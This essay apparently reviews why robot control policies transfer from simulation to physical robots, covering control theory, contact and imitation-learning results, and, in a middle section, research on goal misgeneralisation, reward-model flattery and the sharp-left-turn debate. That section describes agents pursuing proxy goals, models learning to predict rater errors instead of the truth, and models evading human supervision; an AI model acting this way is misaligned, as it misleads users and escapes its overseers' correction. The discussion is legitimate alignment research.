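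Here the physics is linear and the controller has feedback and is optimal for its model, but a tiny mismatch makes it fail, so "almost any competent controller" is too strong a claim. Engineers had already run into the problem. Safonov and Fan recount a 1970s design study in which a Trident submarine's LQG controller made it surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. Another study, for the F-8C Crusader aircraft, concluded that designers needed common sense to modify what pure theory recommended.

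Doyle proved that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin, though not every one of them is fragile. His paper suggests designing the filter as though the system had extra, fictitious noise. For the two-variable system, an engineer can recover nearly the full LQ margins by assuming very strong noise at the actuator instead of noise that hits both variables together. This resembles domain randomisation, since in both cases the designer adds difficulty to the model so that the controller will tolerate the real system. Like an LQG controller, a learned policy that works from incomplete sensor readings has no guaranteed margin. Smoothness and feedback alone don't ensure that it will transfer, but varied training may supply the missing margin.

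### How little learning the standard benchmarks need

Other evidence for the task view comes from very simple learners. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) trained two kinds of simple policy on six movement tasks from OpenAI Gym, a widely used set of tests. A linear policy multiplies the observations, such as joint positions and velocities, by a matrix, much as an LQ regulator does. An RBF policy first passes the observations through a fixed layer of random sine waves and trains only what comes after. The paper compares both with earlier neural-network results from the Gym website.

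| Simulated body | Linear policy | RBF policy | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The scores for the simple policies leave out the random noise that training adds to their actions. With the noise included, the linear policy scored lower than the network on every body except the swimmer. Even so, one matrix can make a simulated humanoid run.

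A year later, *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) simplified the training as well. The program takes the policy's matrix M, draws a random matrix δ, and runs the robot once with M + νδ and once with M − νδ, where ν is a small number. It repeats this for many random matrices and shifts M towards the changes that earned more reward. With a few refinements, such as rescaling the observations, the method matched or beat the data efficiency of the best published methods on the same kind of tasks. The humanoid's average reward passed 11,500, the highest in the literature at the time, and the method needed at least 15 times less computation than its fastest competitor. But results varied widely between runs, and many of the policies did not earn high rewards consistently.

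A policy can score well in a simulator without transferring to new conditions. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the usual benchmark training, which starts every run from nearly the same posture, produced brittle policies. The walker fell after a small disturbance and could not get up, and the swimmer could not turn when the researchers changed its heading. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey from the standpoint of control theory, suggests that the benchmarks have more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning a reasonable way to walk. If so, the success of linear policies shows that the tests were easy and is weak evidence about how such policies would perform on a physical robot.

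In a more relevant experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues next started some runs with the walker lying on the ground, or with the swimmer and ant facing in random directions, and changed the rewards to match. They then pushed the walker and hopper for half a second, which they had never done in training. Policies trained from varied starting states coped best. On the new walker task, the RBF policy with the most sine waves scored highest and the neural network came second. The linear policy could get up and move forward, but with a less efficient gait. Variety in training produced robustness even in policies with no learned hidden layers, which supports the part of the generalisation view about variety but gives no special role to neural networks.

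*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared two ordinary algorithms with versions built for generalisation. It used six simulated control tasks, each with fixed physics, physics drawn from a moderate range, and physics drawn from beyond that range. Of the special methods, EPOpt trains on the environments where the policy does worst, and RL² gives the policy a memory so that it can adapt to the environment it is in. The ordinary algorithms generalised better overall, and did fairly well at interpolation when trained on varied physics. Extrapolation was harder for all the algorithms. EPOpt helped only on tasks with continuous actions, when combined with one of the two ordinary algorithms and one of two network designs.

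These results fit the task view, because no clever learner was necessary. But they fit the generalisation view equally well, because Jang's recipe is also to train an ordinary network on varied data. Packer and colleagues varied only the dynamics, not the goals or rewards, so their work provides no evidence for either view about goals.

Comparisons with less smooth tasks separate the views better. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that deep Q-networks, which choose among discrete actions, decided badly in states only slightly different from those they normally visited, even though the states weren't chosen to fool them. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents in CoinRun, the game on which Langosco and colleagues later based their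 coin experiment, overfitted to their training levels and needed far more levels to generalise well than earlier work on transfer had used. If learning generalised equally well on every task, deep networks should not have struggled so much on these. However, CoinRun agents must also interpret images, while Packer and colleagues' agents received a short list of physical quantities. The contrast therefore supports the task view, but it can't show how much of the difference is due to smoothness.

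### Skills that need more than a linear policy

Defenders of the generalisation view can reply that all this concerns toy problems. Apart from a constant offset, a linear policy must respond to opposite deviations with opposite corrections, so it could not make a robot lift its foot higher both when it drifts to the left of a path and when it drifts to the right. Such a policy seems unlikely to be able to turn a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered hand, where the right correction depends on which fingertips are touching the cube. Linear policies had difficulty even on some of the benchmarks. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) used them to imitate demonstrations and got reasonable results on several bodies, but not competitive ones on the ant and the humanoid within a reasonable training time.

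Robotics has also advanced since 2018. Aljalbout and colleagues describe simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and policies that have transferred from simulation to real robots for two-legged walking, rearranging objects on a table, and assembly with two arms. System 0, the network that balances Figure's humanoid, replaced hand-written code, so engineers could do some version of the job without learning. But that code was over 100,000 lines long, far more complex than a single matrix.

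This reply answers the claim that robot skills are easy to learn, but it is weaker against the claim that smoothness and feedback help a skill transfer once a robot has learned it. Δ and K mean the same thing in the bound whether the policy has one parameter or a billion. A team might need an enormous network to find any policy that turns the cube, and that policy might still transfer to the physical hand because feedback shrinks small errors. To separate learning from transfer, researchers can take policies that perform equally well in simulation and compare them on the physical robot.

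### Equal skill in simulation, unequal transfer

Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) made nearly this comparison in *Crossing the Gap*, using a seven-jointed arm. The arm had to reach a point above a table, push a block to a target, or tilt a plate to slide an object to a goal. They trained policies with and without memory under several kinds of randomisation. The usual kind randomised 31 to 67 physical and sensor parameters, depending on the task. A much cruder kind kept the physics fixed and applied random forces to the simulated robot and objects at every step, which left only 7 to 13 ranges to set. A further version added noise and delays to the observations. Each percentage below comes from 21 trials on the physical arm.

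| Training | Reaching, no memory | Reaching, memory | Pushing, no memory | Pushing, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 19% | 0% | 19% | 10% |
| Randomised parameters | 62% | 14% | 33% | 33% |
| Random forces | 86% | 10% | 81% | 38% |
| Random forces, noisy observations | 71% | 29% | 38% | 14% |

Random forces did best overall, although the team spent several days tuning the parameter ranges and only a few hours tuning the forces. They clearly beat randomised parameters at pushing, but their lead at reaching was less than two standard errors, and Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse. On the sliding task, even the best policy succeeded only once in seven attempts.

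The success of random forces fits the task view fairly well. A policy that has only learned to recover from pushes just needs to bring the arm back on course, which is what a low K means, and it can do so without working out friction or mass. The poor results with memory also support this view, because memory would let a policy identify the world it is in. But those results conflict with Peng and colleagues' finding that memory probably helped. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that their episodes of six to eight seconds may have been too short for a policy to adapt, but Peng and colleagues' episodes lasted about four seconds. Valassakis and colleagues also mention more careful tuning, which seems a likelier explanation.

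The reaching results count against any version of the task view that leaves out the learner. In simulation, each of the eight reaching policies succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time under the conditions it had trained in. On the physical arm, their success ranged from 0 to 86 per cent. The arm, targets and physics were the same for all eight, so apart from chance the difference must come from the policies and how the team trained them.

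## The view that skills can transfer while goals do not

Peng and colleagues gave their puck-pushing policy the target's position as an input, so a miss could be attributed to poor skill rather than a different goal. Most robot results likewise measure how well a policy does a job that engineers specify while it runs. On the view that skills can transfer while goals do not, this is the wrong thing to measure for open-ended agents, because the worry is which job they will take up when training has left that open.

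If agents often generalise competently towards wrong goals, then G, the general claim about learning, is almost as likely without H as with it. Raising G's probability without H from 0.6, the figure in the first illustration, to 0.78 lowers the ratio for H from 1.12 to about 1.01, even if robots do show that learning generalises.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The main evidence comes from Langosco and colleagues, who ran the coin experiment and three others like it. Each agent was a network without memory that received only the pixels of a simple video game. The agents typically trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so they saw a wide variety of layouts.

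In CoinRun, the only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. The test levels placed the coin at a random reachable spot, and several agents trained with different random seeds generally ran past it. An agent can run into the coin by chance, so the team worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than that, which suggests that the coin influenced its path, though far too little.

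They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. At 2 per cent, an agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2 per cent of its training reward, compared with none when the coin was never moved, so a small penalty was enough to change what the network learned.

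Running right and running to the wall were also indistinguishable in training, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to separate them. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time. Training had also produced a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just left of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to it. The policy and the critic had thus learned different proxies for reaching the coin.

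The next two experiments used mazes. In the first, a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The team then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that going to the corner first and then covering the last few squares loses very little reward. With the team's discount factor of 0.999, ten extra steps reduce the reward by about 1 per cent.

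In the second maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the red line was in the way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than gems, and nothing in the training data showed that preference.

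The last game was a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so the agent did well by collecting every key it could. In the test mazes, keys outnumbered chests two to one. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

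In a separate check, the researchers tested the statistical criterion for goal misgeneralisation in a 20-by-20 grid. The criterion gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced a path to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random unless it met a memorised route. The criterion can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill, but the researchers scripted these paths, so the check is not evidence about what training produces.

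The games show that the failure can happen but not how often it does, because Langosco and colleagues chose games with a proxy that agents were likely to learn. They still argue that the necessary conditions are common. Training has to be varied enough to teach a robust skill, and some proxy has to correlate with the reward in training but not later. They expect networks to learn a proxy when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal does, or when it offers more frequent rewards, as keys do compared with chests.

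*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the phenomenon in other kinds of system. In one example, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It trained alongside a bot that always took the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the team substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalised repeatedly. Ideally, it would have tried other orders after the first penalty. When the team instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of capability.

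Another example used Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. The researchers gave it ten sample dialogues in which an assistant evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked the user a question before answering, and might ask for the value of 6. The harm is trivial, but Gopher had been trained on a great deal of arithmetic, so extensive knowledge did not by itself prevent the error.

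### Why more of the same data does not help

These cases share a structure, which Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define precisely. Let S be the set of distributions available in training, U the training objective and Ũ some other goal. The training environment is ambiguous between the two goals if they have the same optimal policies throughout training:

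argmax_π E_σ[U | π] = argmax_π E_σ[Ũ | π] for every σ in S.

In CoinRun, U is "reach the coin" and Ũ could be "reach the right-hand end". The coin is at the right-hand end in the training levels, so perfect play is equally likely under either goal. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and an observer's odds between the goals would not change however many of these levels they watched the agent play.

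Under the second definition, Ũ diverges substantially from U if there is some distribution on which every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by the standard of U. Friedl and colleagues then prove a lemma about any training method that does not favor some agents over others when all of them are optimal in training. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may produce an agent that pursues Ũ on new distributions. This is because an agent that pursues Ũ everywhere is optimal for U throughout training, so it is one of the agents the method may produce.

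The lemma adds little to the definitions, and its "may" could mean any probability above zero. Real training methods have biases towards some agents over others that score equally well. In CoinRun these biases consistently favoured running right, but in another setting they could favour the intended goal just as consistently. The lemma does establish that, where two goals are ambiguous, the outcome depends on those biases and not on the amount of data. Richens and Everitt, whose theorem about causal models left open which goal an agent learns, co-wrote the paper.

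In a game, developers can remove the ambiguity by moving some coins. Removing it is harder when they cannot tell what the right answer is. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI system that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. If every training label is right, the system could have learned either to report whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say about it. The two would give different answers only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find, which the engineer cannot label reliably.

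If the engineer's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, predicting the engineer scores strictly better than telling the truth, and the paper proves that every agent that can perform optimally under all shifts will predict the engineer. These results apply to training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, and they leave open whether developers could do better by examining the network's internal workings.

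### What a wrong goal costs

A mismatch in physics usually reduces a controller's performance slightly at first and more as the mismatch grows, as it did for the one-number controller. An engineer who tests a controller under a mild mismatch therefore gets some warning of how a larger one would affect it.

Losses from a wrong goal follow a different pattern. Let q be the share of situations that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one, and c the average loss in those situations. The expected loss is qc. In ambiguous training q is zero, so the expected loss is zero for any c, and training scores give no information about c. In the CoinRun test levels, the agent lost the entire reward whenever it ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues add that a competent agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can cause only accidents.

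This contrast is real but easy to overstate. The key collector wasted time on surplus keys but still opened some chests, so an agent with the wrong goal can still partly succeed at the intended task. Training can also fail to reveal large differences in skill. Valassakis and colleagues' reaching policies performed almost equally well in simulation but very unequally on the physical arm. Underdetermination therefore affects both skills and goals, and the stronger reason for treating them differently is what happens after the first mistake.

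### Feedback after training

Lucius Bushnaq, who researches how neural networks work internally, makes this argument in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire in August 2026. He imagines a model that has learned to calculate logarithms but has also picked up a false rule from its training data, that the answers nearly always start with a 2. The model later uses this rule while writing code to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm. The simulation comes out wrong, so the model looks for the error and eventually finds the bad logarithm. It does this without supervision because it needs a correct answer for its own purposes and can detect that it doesn't have one.

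Suppose that the training data should have taught the model to be nice, but the people rating its answers sometimes rewarded flattery. The model ends up wanting both to seem nice and to make people depend on it. It may well notice this, but it will judge the desire for dependence by the values it already has, which include that desire. It might discard the flattery or the niceness, or blend the two into something new, and it can't learn from a failed simulation which of these is the error.

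Bushnaq finds the same pattern in human evolution. Adrenaline helps a person who meets a tiger but hinders one taking a mathematics test, so people learn to calm themselves before tests. They have made no similar effort to realign their desire for sex with reproduction, and have instead invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

The essay also argues that training teaches general ability more reliably than good values. General ability improves the score on almost any task, so even a badly designed task tends to teach some of it. If engineers meant to train a model on weather records but accidentally used the Spanish Wikipedia, the model would still learn a good deal. Good values improve the score only where the supervision is accurate, and can otherwise lower it. A model that cared about honesty would pass up the points that raters award for flattery, so training would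 favor a model that took them. This matches the result about an engineer who makes learnable mistakes, with raters in place of the engineer.

Closed-loop control gives robots a simpler form of the same kind of correction. The agent that followed the wrong bot from sphere to sphere is a small example of the other half of the argument, that goals do not transfer. Its penalties were evidence that it was doing the wrong thing, but its training had never given it a reason to change course in response.

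The difference between skills and goals is one of degree. An agent can correct its skills only where mistakes have visible consequences. If it gives someone bad advice about their retirement in 30 years, it may never find out that the advice was bad. Goals also get some correction, because people complain, withdraw permission or retrain the system. Bushnaq argues that this correction has to come from people, and that it stops if they no longer supervise the agent or the agent evades their supervision.

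An agent could also have the goal of doing what its users want. If it misunderstood what they want, that would be a mistaken belief, and their reactions would help to correct it, just as the faulty bridge helped to correct the mistake about the logarithm. Bushnaq accepts this possibility but replies that developers must first instil that goal, cleanly enough for it to dominate the agent's other goals. If training can do this reliably, most of the asymmetry between skills and goals disappears, so the disagreement is about how hard this is to do.

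### The case that goals generalise further than skills

The dispute goes back at least to *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022). Soares predicted that some AI system would generalise far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that at the same moment its alignment would turn out to be shallow. People often call this event the sharp left turn. The main analogy was evolution, which selected apes for passing on their genes but produced humans who don't aim to do so.

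Beren Millidge defended the opposite view in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), arguing that judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they are good at getting it. Millidge saw the same pattern in language model training. The reward model, which scores answers by how well people would like them, is often only a small addition to a much larger network, and it takes far less effort to train than the abilities it steers. Uncertainty about values is also easier to handle, because an agent that is unsure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and avoid it. Assuming the worst does not help an agent build a bridge when it is unsure how.

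Much of this depends on pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict human text. The text is full of people praising, blaming and explaining themselves, so the model learns what people value. Later training then has to connect the model's behaviour to a concept it already has, which should take less data than teaching the concept from nothing. CoinRun agents began as random networks for which a coin was just a patch of pixels, and running right was easier to learn than collecting the coin. For a pretrained model, collecting the coin may be easier to learn. If so, when the training data fits several goals, the model's biases would often favour the intended one, and the games would make the problem look worse than it is.

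Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed the arguments on both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), and readers who replied strengthened the optimists' case. One pointed out that developers can give a model a long written specification of how it should behave, whereas evolution gave humans only crude and conflicting drives, such as those for food and comfort. Another argued that goals expressed in concepts carry over to new circumstances better than goals tied to particular sensations, because concepts serve to generalize. A third questioned the evolutionary analogy, arguing that although human life has changed enormously, people still avoid pain and injury, including from cars, which their ancestors never encountered. By the same reasoning, a rule against killing people could survive a large change in an AI system's abilities if training had reinforced it heavily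 enough.

The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* bases its reassurance more directly on machine learning's record in unfamiliar conditions. Image classifiers don't sort pictures exactly as people do, and tiny alterations that no human would notice can make them fail, but they can still be reliable enough to use. Strange motivations might similarly produce safe enough behaviour, in both present and more powerful systems. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that an AI system's values match human values exactly. It is less reassuring where c is very large, since a misclassified photograph normally does little harm, while an agent may be able to do something irreversible.

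Byrnes thinks the two sides are partly answering different questions. He agrees with the optimists that a robust motivation to be obedient or helpful can guide an AI system in a wide variety of situations. The pessimists doubt that the motivation is robust in the first place. They are concerned with the shift that occurs when a system generates ideas, discards the bad ones and builds on the rest without limit, as human science does. Its concepts and options would then keep changing, and a goal defined in the old concepts might no longer match what its designers meant. Byrnes judged that no public model of early 2025 developed ideas in this way to any significant degree, so the good behaviour of those models could not show which side was right. One reader replied that if progress is gradual, problems should appear in mild forms first, and developers could correct each generation before training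 the next.

Recent experiments test whether reading about good behaviour makes a model behave well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares two versions of a model, one trained on documents about aligned AI and the other on documents about misaligned AI, between pretraining and the final stages of training. The documents affected behaviour in tests that resembled them, but the difference between the versions faded in less similar tests and was no longer substantial in realistic conversations and agent tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports a more encouraging result from May 2026, in which teaching models the content of the specification they should follow improved how they generalised from later alignment training. The two results are compatible. Knowledge of the intended goal seems to help when later training ties behaviour to it, but may do little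 alone.

Millidge's argument gives the generalisation view only limited support. Its case for optimism rests on what language models learn about people from text, and a controller trained only on simulated ground learns nothing about people. The quadruped would cross snow equally well whether or not language models tend to acquire the right goals, so even if Millidge is right, the quadruped's success is very weak evidence for H.

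## Whether transfer fails where smoothness fails

On the task view, a robot trained in simulation works in the physical world because small errors in the simulator cause only small errors in its motion. If so, transfer should get worse wherever small errors have large effects, as they can when a robot touches something. Most useful robot tasks involve contact, so there are many chances to check this.

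### Why contact is abrupt

Suppose a robot's finger moves towards a block on a table. Until the finger arrives, moving it further does nothing to the block. After that, every extra millimetre pushes the block along. If the block is a distance d away and the finger moves by u, the block moves by

f(u) = max(0, u − d).

This simplifies an example from *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (Suh, Pang and Tedrake, 2021). The function f is continuous with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at contact. In other cases, such as a finger that can either catch the edge of a block or slip past it, a tiny change in position can lead to a very different outcome, and no finite Lipschitz constant holds. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (Pang, Suh and colleagues, 2022) describes contact as many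 smooth regimes with boundaries between them. For a hand turning an object, there can be trillions of regimes, too many for a planner to consider one by one.

Methods that follow slopes have trouble here, because before contact the slope is zero and gives no hint that moving further would help. Reinforcement learning gets round this by trying randomly perturbed actions. If the perturbation w has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the learner in effect works with the average

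f_σ(u) = E[f(u + w)],

whose slope is the probability that the perturbed finger reaches the block. One standard deviation short of contact, that slope is already 0.16. The average behaves as if the finger could push from a distance.

When the outcome itself jumps, the learner has to compare outcomes instead of averaging slopes. A step from 0 to 1 has zero slope at almost every sampled point, so the sampled slopes average to zero even where the smoothed function rises steeply. Standard reinforcement learning compares outcomes, which may be one reason it succeeded on contact tasks where older methods struggled.

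Pang and colleagues proved that, for simple systems, random averaging is equivalent to smoothing the contact equations directly. Their planner, which used smoothed equations and no neural network, achieved results comparable to reinforcement learning with far less computation. This supports the task view, since much of the success with contact seems to come from smoothing rather than from anything special about networks.

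However, smoothing changes only the training problem, and the physical block stays as hard as before. A policy trained with noise will tend to avoid actions that work only if the finger lands in exactly the right place, which should help it transfer. But smoothing can do harm when only such actions work. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) describes control problems in which this kind of training almost filters out the true solution. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) smooths only the stiff contacts when training fast movements for real robots.

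### When a policy's score becomes a fractal

Small differences can also grow through repetition, without any contact. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, analyse how this affects the total discounted score J(θ) of a policy with parameters θ. In a chaotic system, the distance between two nearly identical runs grows roughly as e^(λt), where λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. Discounting shrinks the weight of step t by γᵗ. If λ is greater than −log γ, the growth wins, and the guarantee on how much the score can change weakens to

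|J(θ) − J(θ′)| ≤ C ‖θ − θ′‖^α, with α = −log γ / λ.

Since α is then below 1, J can be a fractal, jagged at every scale, with no slope for training to follow. At γ = 0.99, this can happen once differences grow by about 1 per cent a step, the same rate at which the earlier bound on the performance gap failed.

This can happen even without rough physics. In one of their examples, the next state is the action, clipped to between −1 and 1. The policy multiplies the state s by θ, and each step adds a penalty of |s|. With θ = 1.1 and γ = 0.99, a run that starts exactly at zero has no penalty, while one that starts a millionth away reaches the limit after about 145 steps and has a total discounted penalty of at least 23, out of a maximum of 100.

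Wang and colleagues also measured roughness in three simulated tasks. For a simple pendulum, α was close to 1. For the acrobot, a double pendulum known for chaos, it was about 0.43 at γ = 0.9, so a parameter change a hundred times smaller would have an effect on the score only about seven times smaller. The one-legged hopper's score was almost a straight line at γ = 0.8 but had no usable slope at γ = 0.99.

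Yet Rajeswaran and colleagues successfully trained the hopper with a linear policy. The measurements may be consistent with that success, because they were made with randomly drawn policy parameters and the policy's noise switched off. During training, the policy presumably leaves the chaotic region once it reaches a steady gait in which disturbances die out. A policy still in that region would probably transfer badly, since a small error in mass disturbs the closed loop much as a small error in a policy parameter does. Chaos therefore threatens transfer, but whether it occurs depends on the policy as well as the physics.

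### Smooth, stable and still fragile

A theorem about imitation is a sharper example of the same point. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* considers a learner that receives n recordings of an expert, each H steps long, and must then act without knowing the physics or being able to practise. The physics and the expert are both smooth and deterministic. They are also stable, so the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, whether the expert is in control or nobody is. The starting states match those in the recordings, so only the learner's own mistakes can lead it to states unlike the recorded ones.

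The theorem applies to "simple" policies. These respond smoothly to the current state and have no memory, and any random noise they add is the same in every state. For a certain family of systems, a learner can match the expert on the recorded states with an error of about εₙ. But for any learner that produces a simple policy, there is at least one system in the family where its expected error when acting is at least

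C · min(1.05ᴴ εₙ, 1/(ML²)).

Here C is a constant, L is the policy's Lipschitz constant, and M is a bound on how quickly the policy's slope can change. At 50 actions a second, 1.05ᴴ passes 17,000 after four seconds, although the second term caps the total.

The proof uses two systems whose recordings look identical because the expert never deviates in one particular direction. In one of the systems, copying the expert's recorded actions cancels a coupling that had kept deviations in that direction under control, so the learner has to add its own correction, a. For one choice of the paper's parameter, each step multiplies a deviation by 1.5 + a in the first system and by a − 0.875 in the second. Deviations shrink in the first only if a is below −0.5, and in the second only if a is above −0.125. No value of a works for both, and the learner can't determine from the recordings which system it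 is in. In simulations of this case, the learner's error when acting rose during training while its error on held-out recordings fell.

When actions are discrete, errors grow at most polynomially with H. A learner choosing among chess moves can often match the expert's move exactly and so stay on the expert's path. A learner that outputs a joint angle is almost never exactly right, so it is always slightly off the path and must be able to get back. Continuous tasks are less forgiving in this respect, which counts against explaining robot transfer by saying that continuous tasks are easy.

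The theorem does not hold for some more complex policies. For example, a policy with memory can work out which system it is in. Many robot engineers use action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions before it observes the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth of the error when the physics is stable on its own. Less feedback helps here because the learner's slightly wrong reactions cause the instability, and the physics would damp the error if left alone.

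If the physics is unstable without control, no method that learns only from ordinary recordings of an expert can rule out exponential growth in its errors. Zhang and colleagues show that adding noise while the expert acts helps, because the recordings then include recoveries from small deviations. The theorem does not apply to policies that practise in a simulator, but it shows that smooth, stable physics alone cannot guarantee robustness.

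### A quadruped that needed no randomisation

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged Laikago robot to trot and pace in a simulator with fixed physics. The policies worked on the physical robot without adaptation. When trotting, the robot carried an extra 10 kilograms and tolerated a delay of 16 milliseconds, much as in simulation, but it could climb a slope of only 4 degrees, compared with 11 in simulation.

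An earlier team had failed to transfer similar gaits directly to the same model of robot. Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their motors pulled only gently towards the joint angles the policy requested. They varied these choices one at a time, with and without randomising the mass, inertia, motor stiffness and delay.

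| Policy | Sideways push withstood in simulation | Delay tolerated in simulation | Worked on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, original design | 43 N | 17 ms | yes |
| Pacing, no velocity estimate | 22 N | 12 ms | no |
| Pacing, no velocity estimate, randomised | 13 N | 38 ms | no |
| Trotting, original design | 50 N | 17 ms | yes |
| Trotting, stiff joints | 18 N | 17 ms | no |
| Trotting, stiff joints, randomised | 12 N | 41 ms | no |

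Randomisation did not fix either of the altered designs. It mainly trained the policies to tolerate long delays, but the robot's real delay was usually under 4 milliseconds.

The result for stiff joints is directly relevant to contact. The stiff-legged robot was sensitive to exactly when each foot touched down, and it sometimes kicked backwards because the policy acted as if a foot were on the ground while it was still in the air. A soft joint yields when a foot lands early, so a small timing error causes only a small force error. The engineers made the closed loop smoother by lowering one number in the motor controller from 160 to 40, although the ground was equally hard for both versions.

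This experiment is evidence against the idea that transfer requires varied physics in training. Variety may still have helped, because training added random noise to every action, which resembles the random forces that worked well for Valassakis and colleagues. Peng and colleagues' arm, by contrast, never succeeded without randomisation. The most likely explanation is that randomising the physics helps when the simulator is wrong about something important. When Xie and colleagues randomised only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds, the longest delay the robot could tolerate rose to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on hardware.

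### Contact tasks in recent work

Trotting policies transfer even though the robot's feet hit the ground several times a second, so contact alone clearly does not prevent transfer. Results from robot arms and hands are more mixed. *TDC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling how an arm yields to force, describes errors in simulated contact as the central challenge and force-related behaviour as particularly hard to transfer. In its method, the policy predicts only the direction of the adjustment, and engineers set the strength by hand. *ConCent* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning often exploits physically unrealistic contacts in simulation, and that randomisation often fails to fix this. In a pick-and-insert task, ordinary reinforcement learning did not transfer reliably. Transfer became more reliable when the researchers confined the policy to the kind of contact recorded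 in one real demonstration.

*Dex-X* (2026) had more success with a hand that picks up a cube. Contact timing and the division of force among the fingers were similar in simulation and on the robot. The real hand lifted about 5.7 millimetres too high, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error in wrist position to arm flex, object placement and camera calibration. An error of that size matters little when lifting a cube but could easily make an insertion fail.

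These papers use different robots and methods, so we can't tell from them how much of the difficulty is due to contact itself. Valassakis and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence, because they trained the same arm by the same methods to reach for a point, which involves no contact, and to push a block. For policies without memory, success on the physical arm was 29 percentage points lower at pushing than at reaching when training randomised the physical parameters, but only 5 points lower when training used random forces instead. How much contact reduces success may therefore depend a good deal on the training. But even the 29-point difference is slightly under two standard errors, and pushing differs from reaching in ways other than contact.

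### Random tests and worst cases

All these figures are averages over fairly ordinary conditions. If feedback shrank errors in every state, it would also limit the damage from the worst sequence of small disturbances. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested this by training a second network to find disturbances that make a walking robot fall. In simulation, the kinds of random pushes engineers normally use caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned pushes, with the same maximum force, always made the robot fall.

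Random and worst-case tests normally give somewhat different results, even in a perfectly smooth system. Take the closed loop x′ = 0.9x + w, where each disturbance w is either Δ or −Δ. If the signs are random, x typically stays within two or three times Δ. If every disturbance has the same sign, x approaches 10Δ. A robot that fell when x reached 8Δ would seldom fall in random tests, but a steady push of size Δ would always make it fall.

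Shi and colleagues then tested a much stronger controller, from the winning entry in an underground robotics competition. A sequence of misleading commands and small sensor errors destabilised it on flat ground, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The sensor errors were about as large as those the robot's own estimates can contain. In simulation, a learned attacker also used the edges of stairs, where trouble would be expected on the task view, but it could destabilise the controller without them. After further training that included some of the learned disturbances, the controller withstood a newly trained attacker, so the weakness was at least partly repairable.

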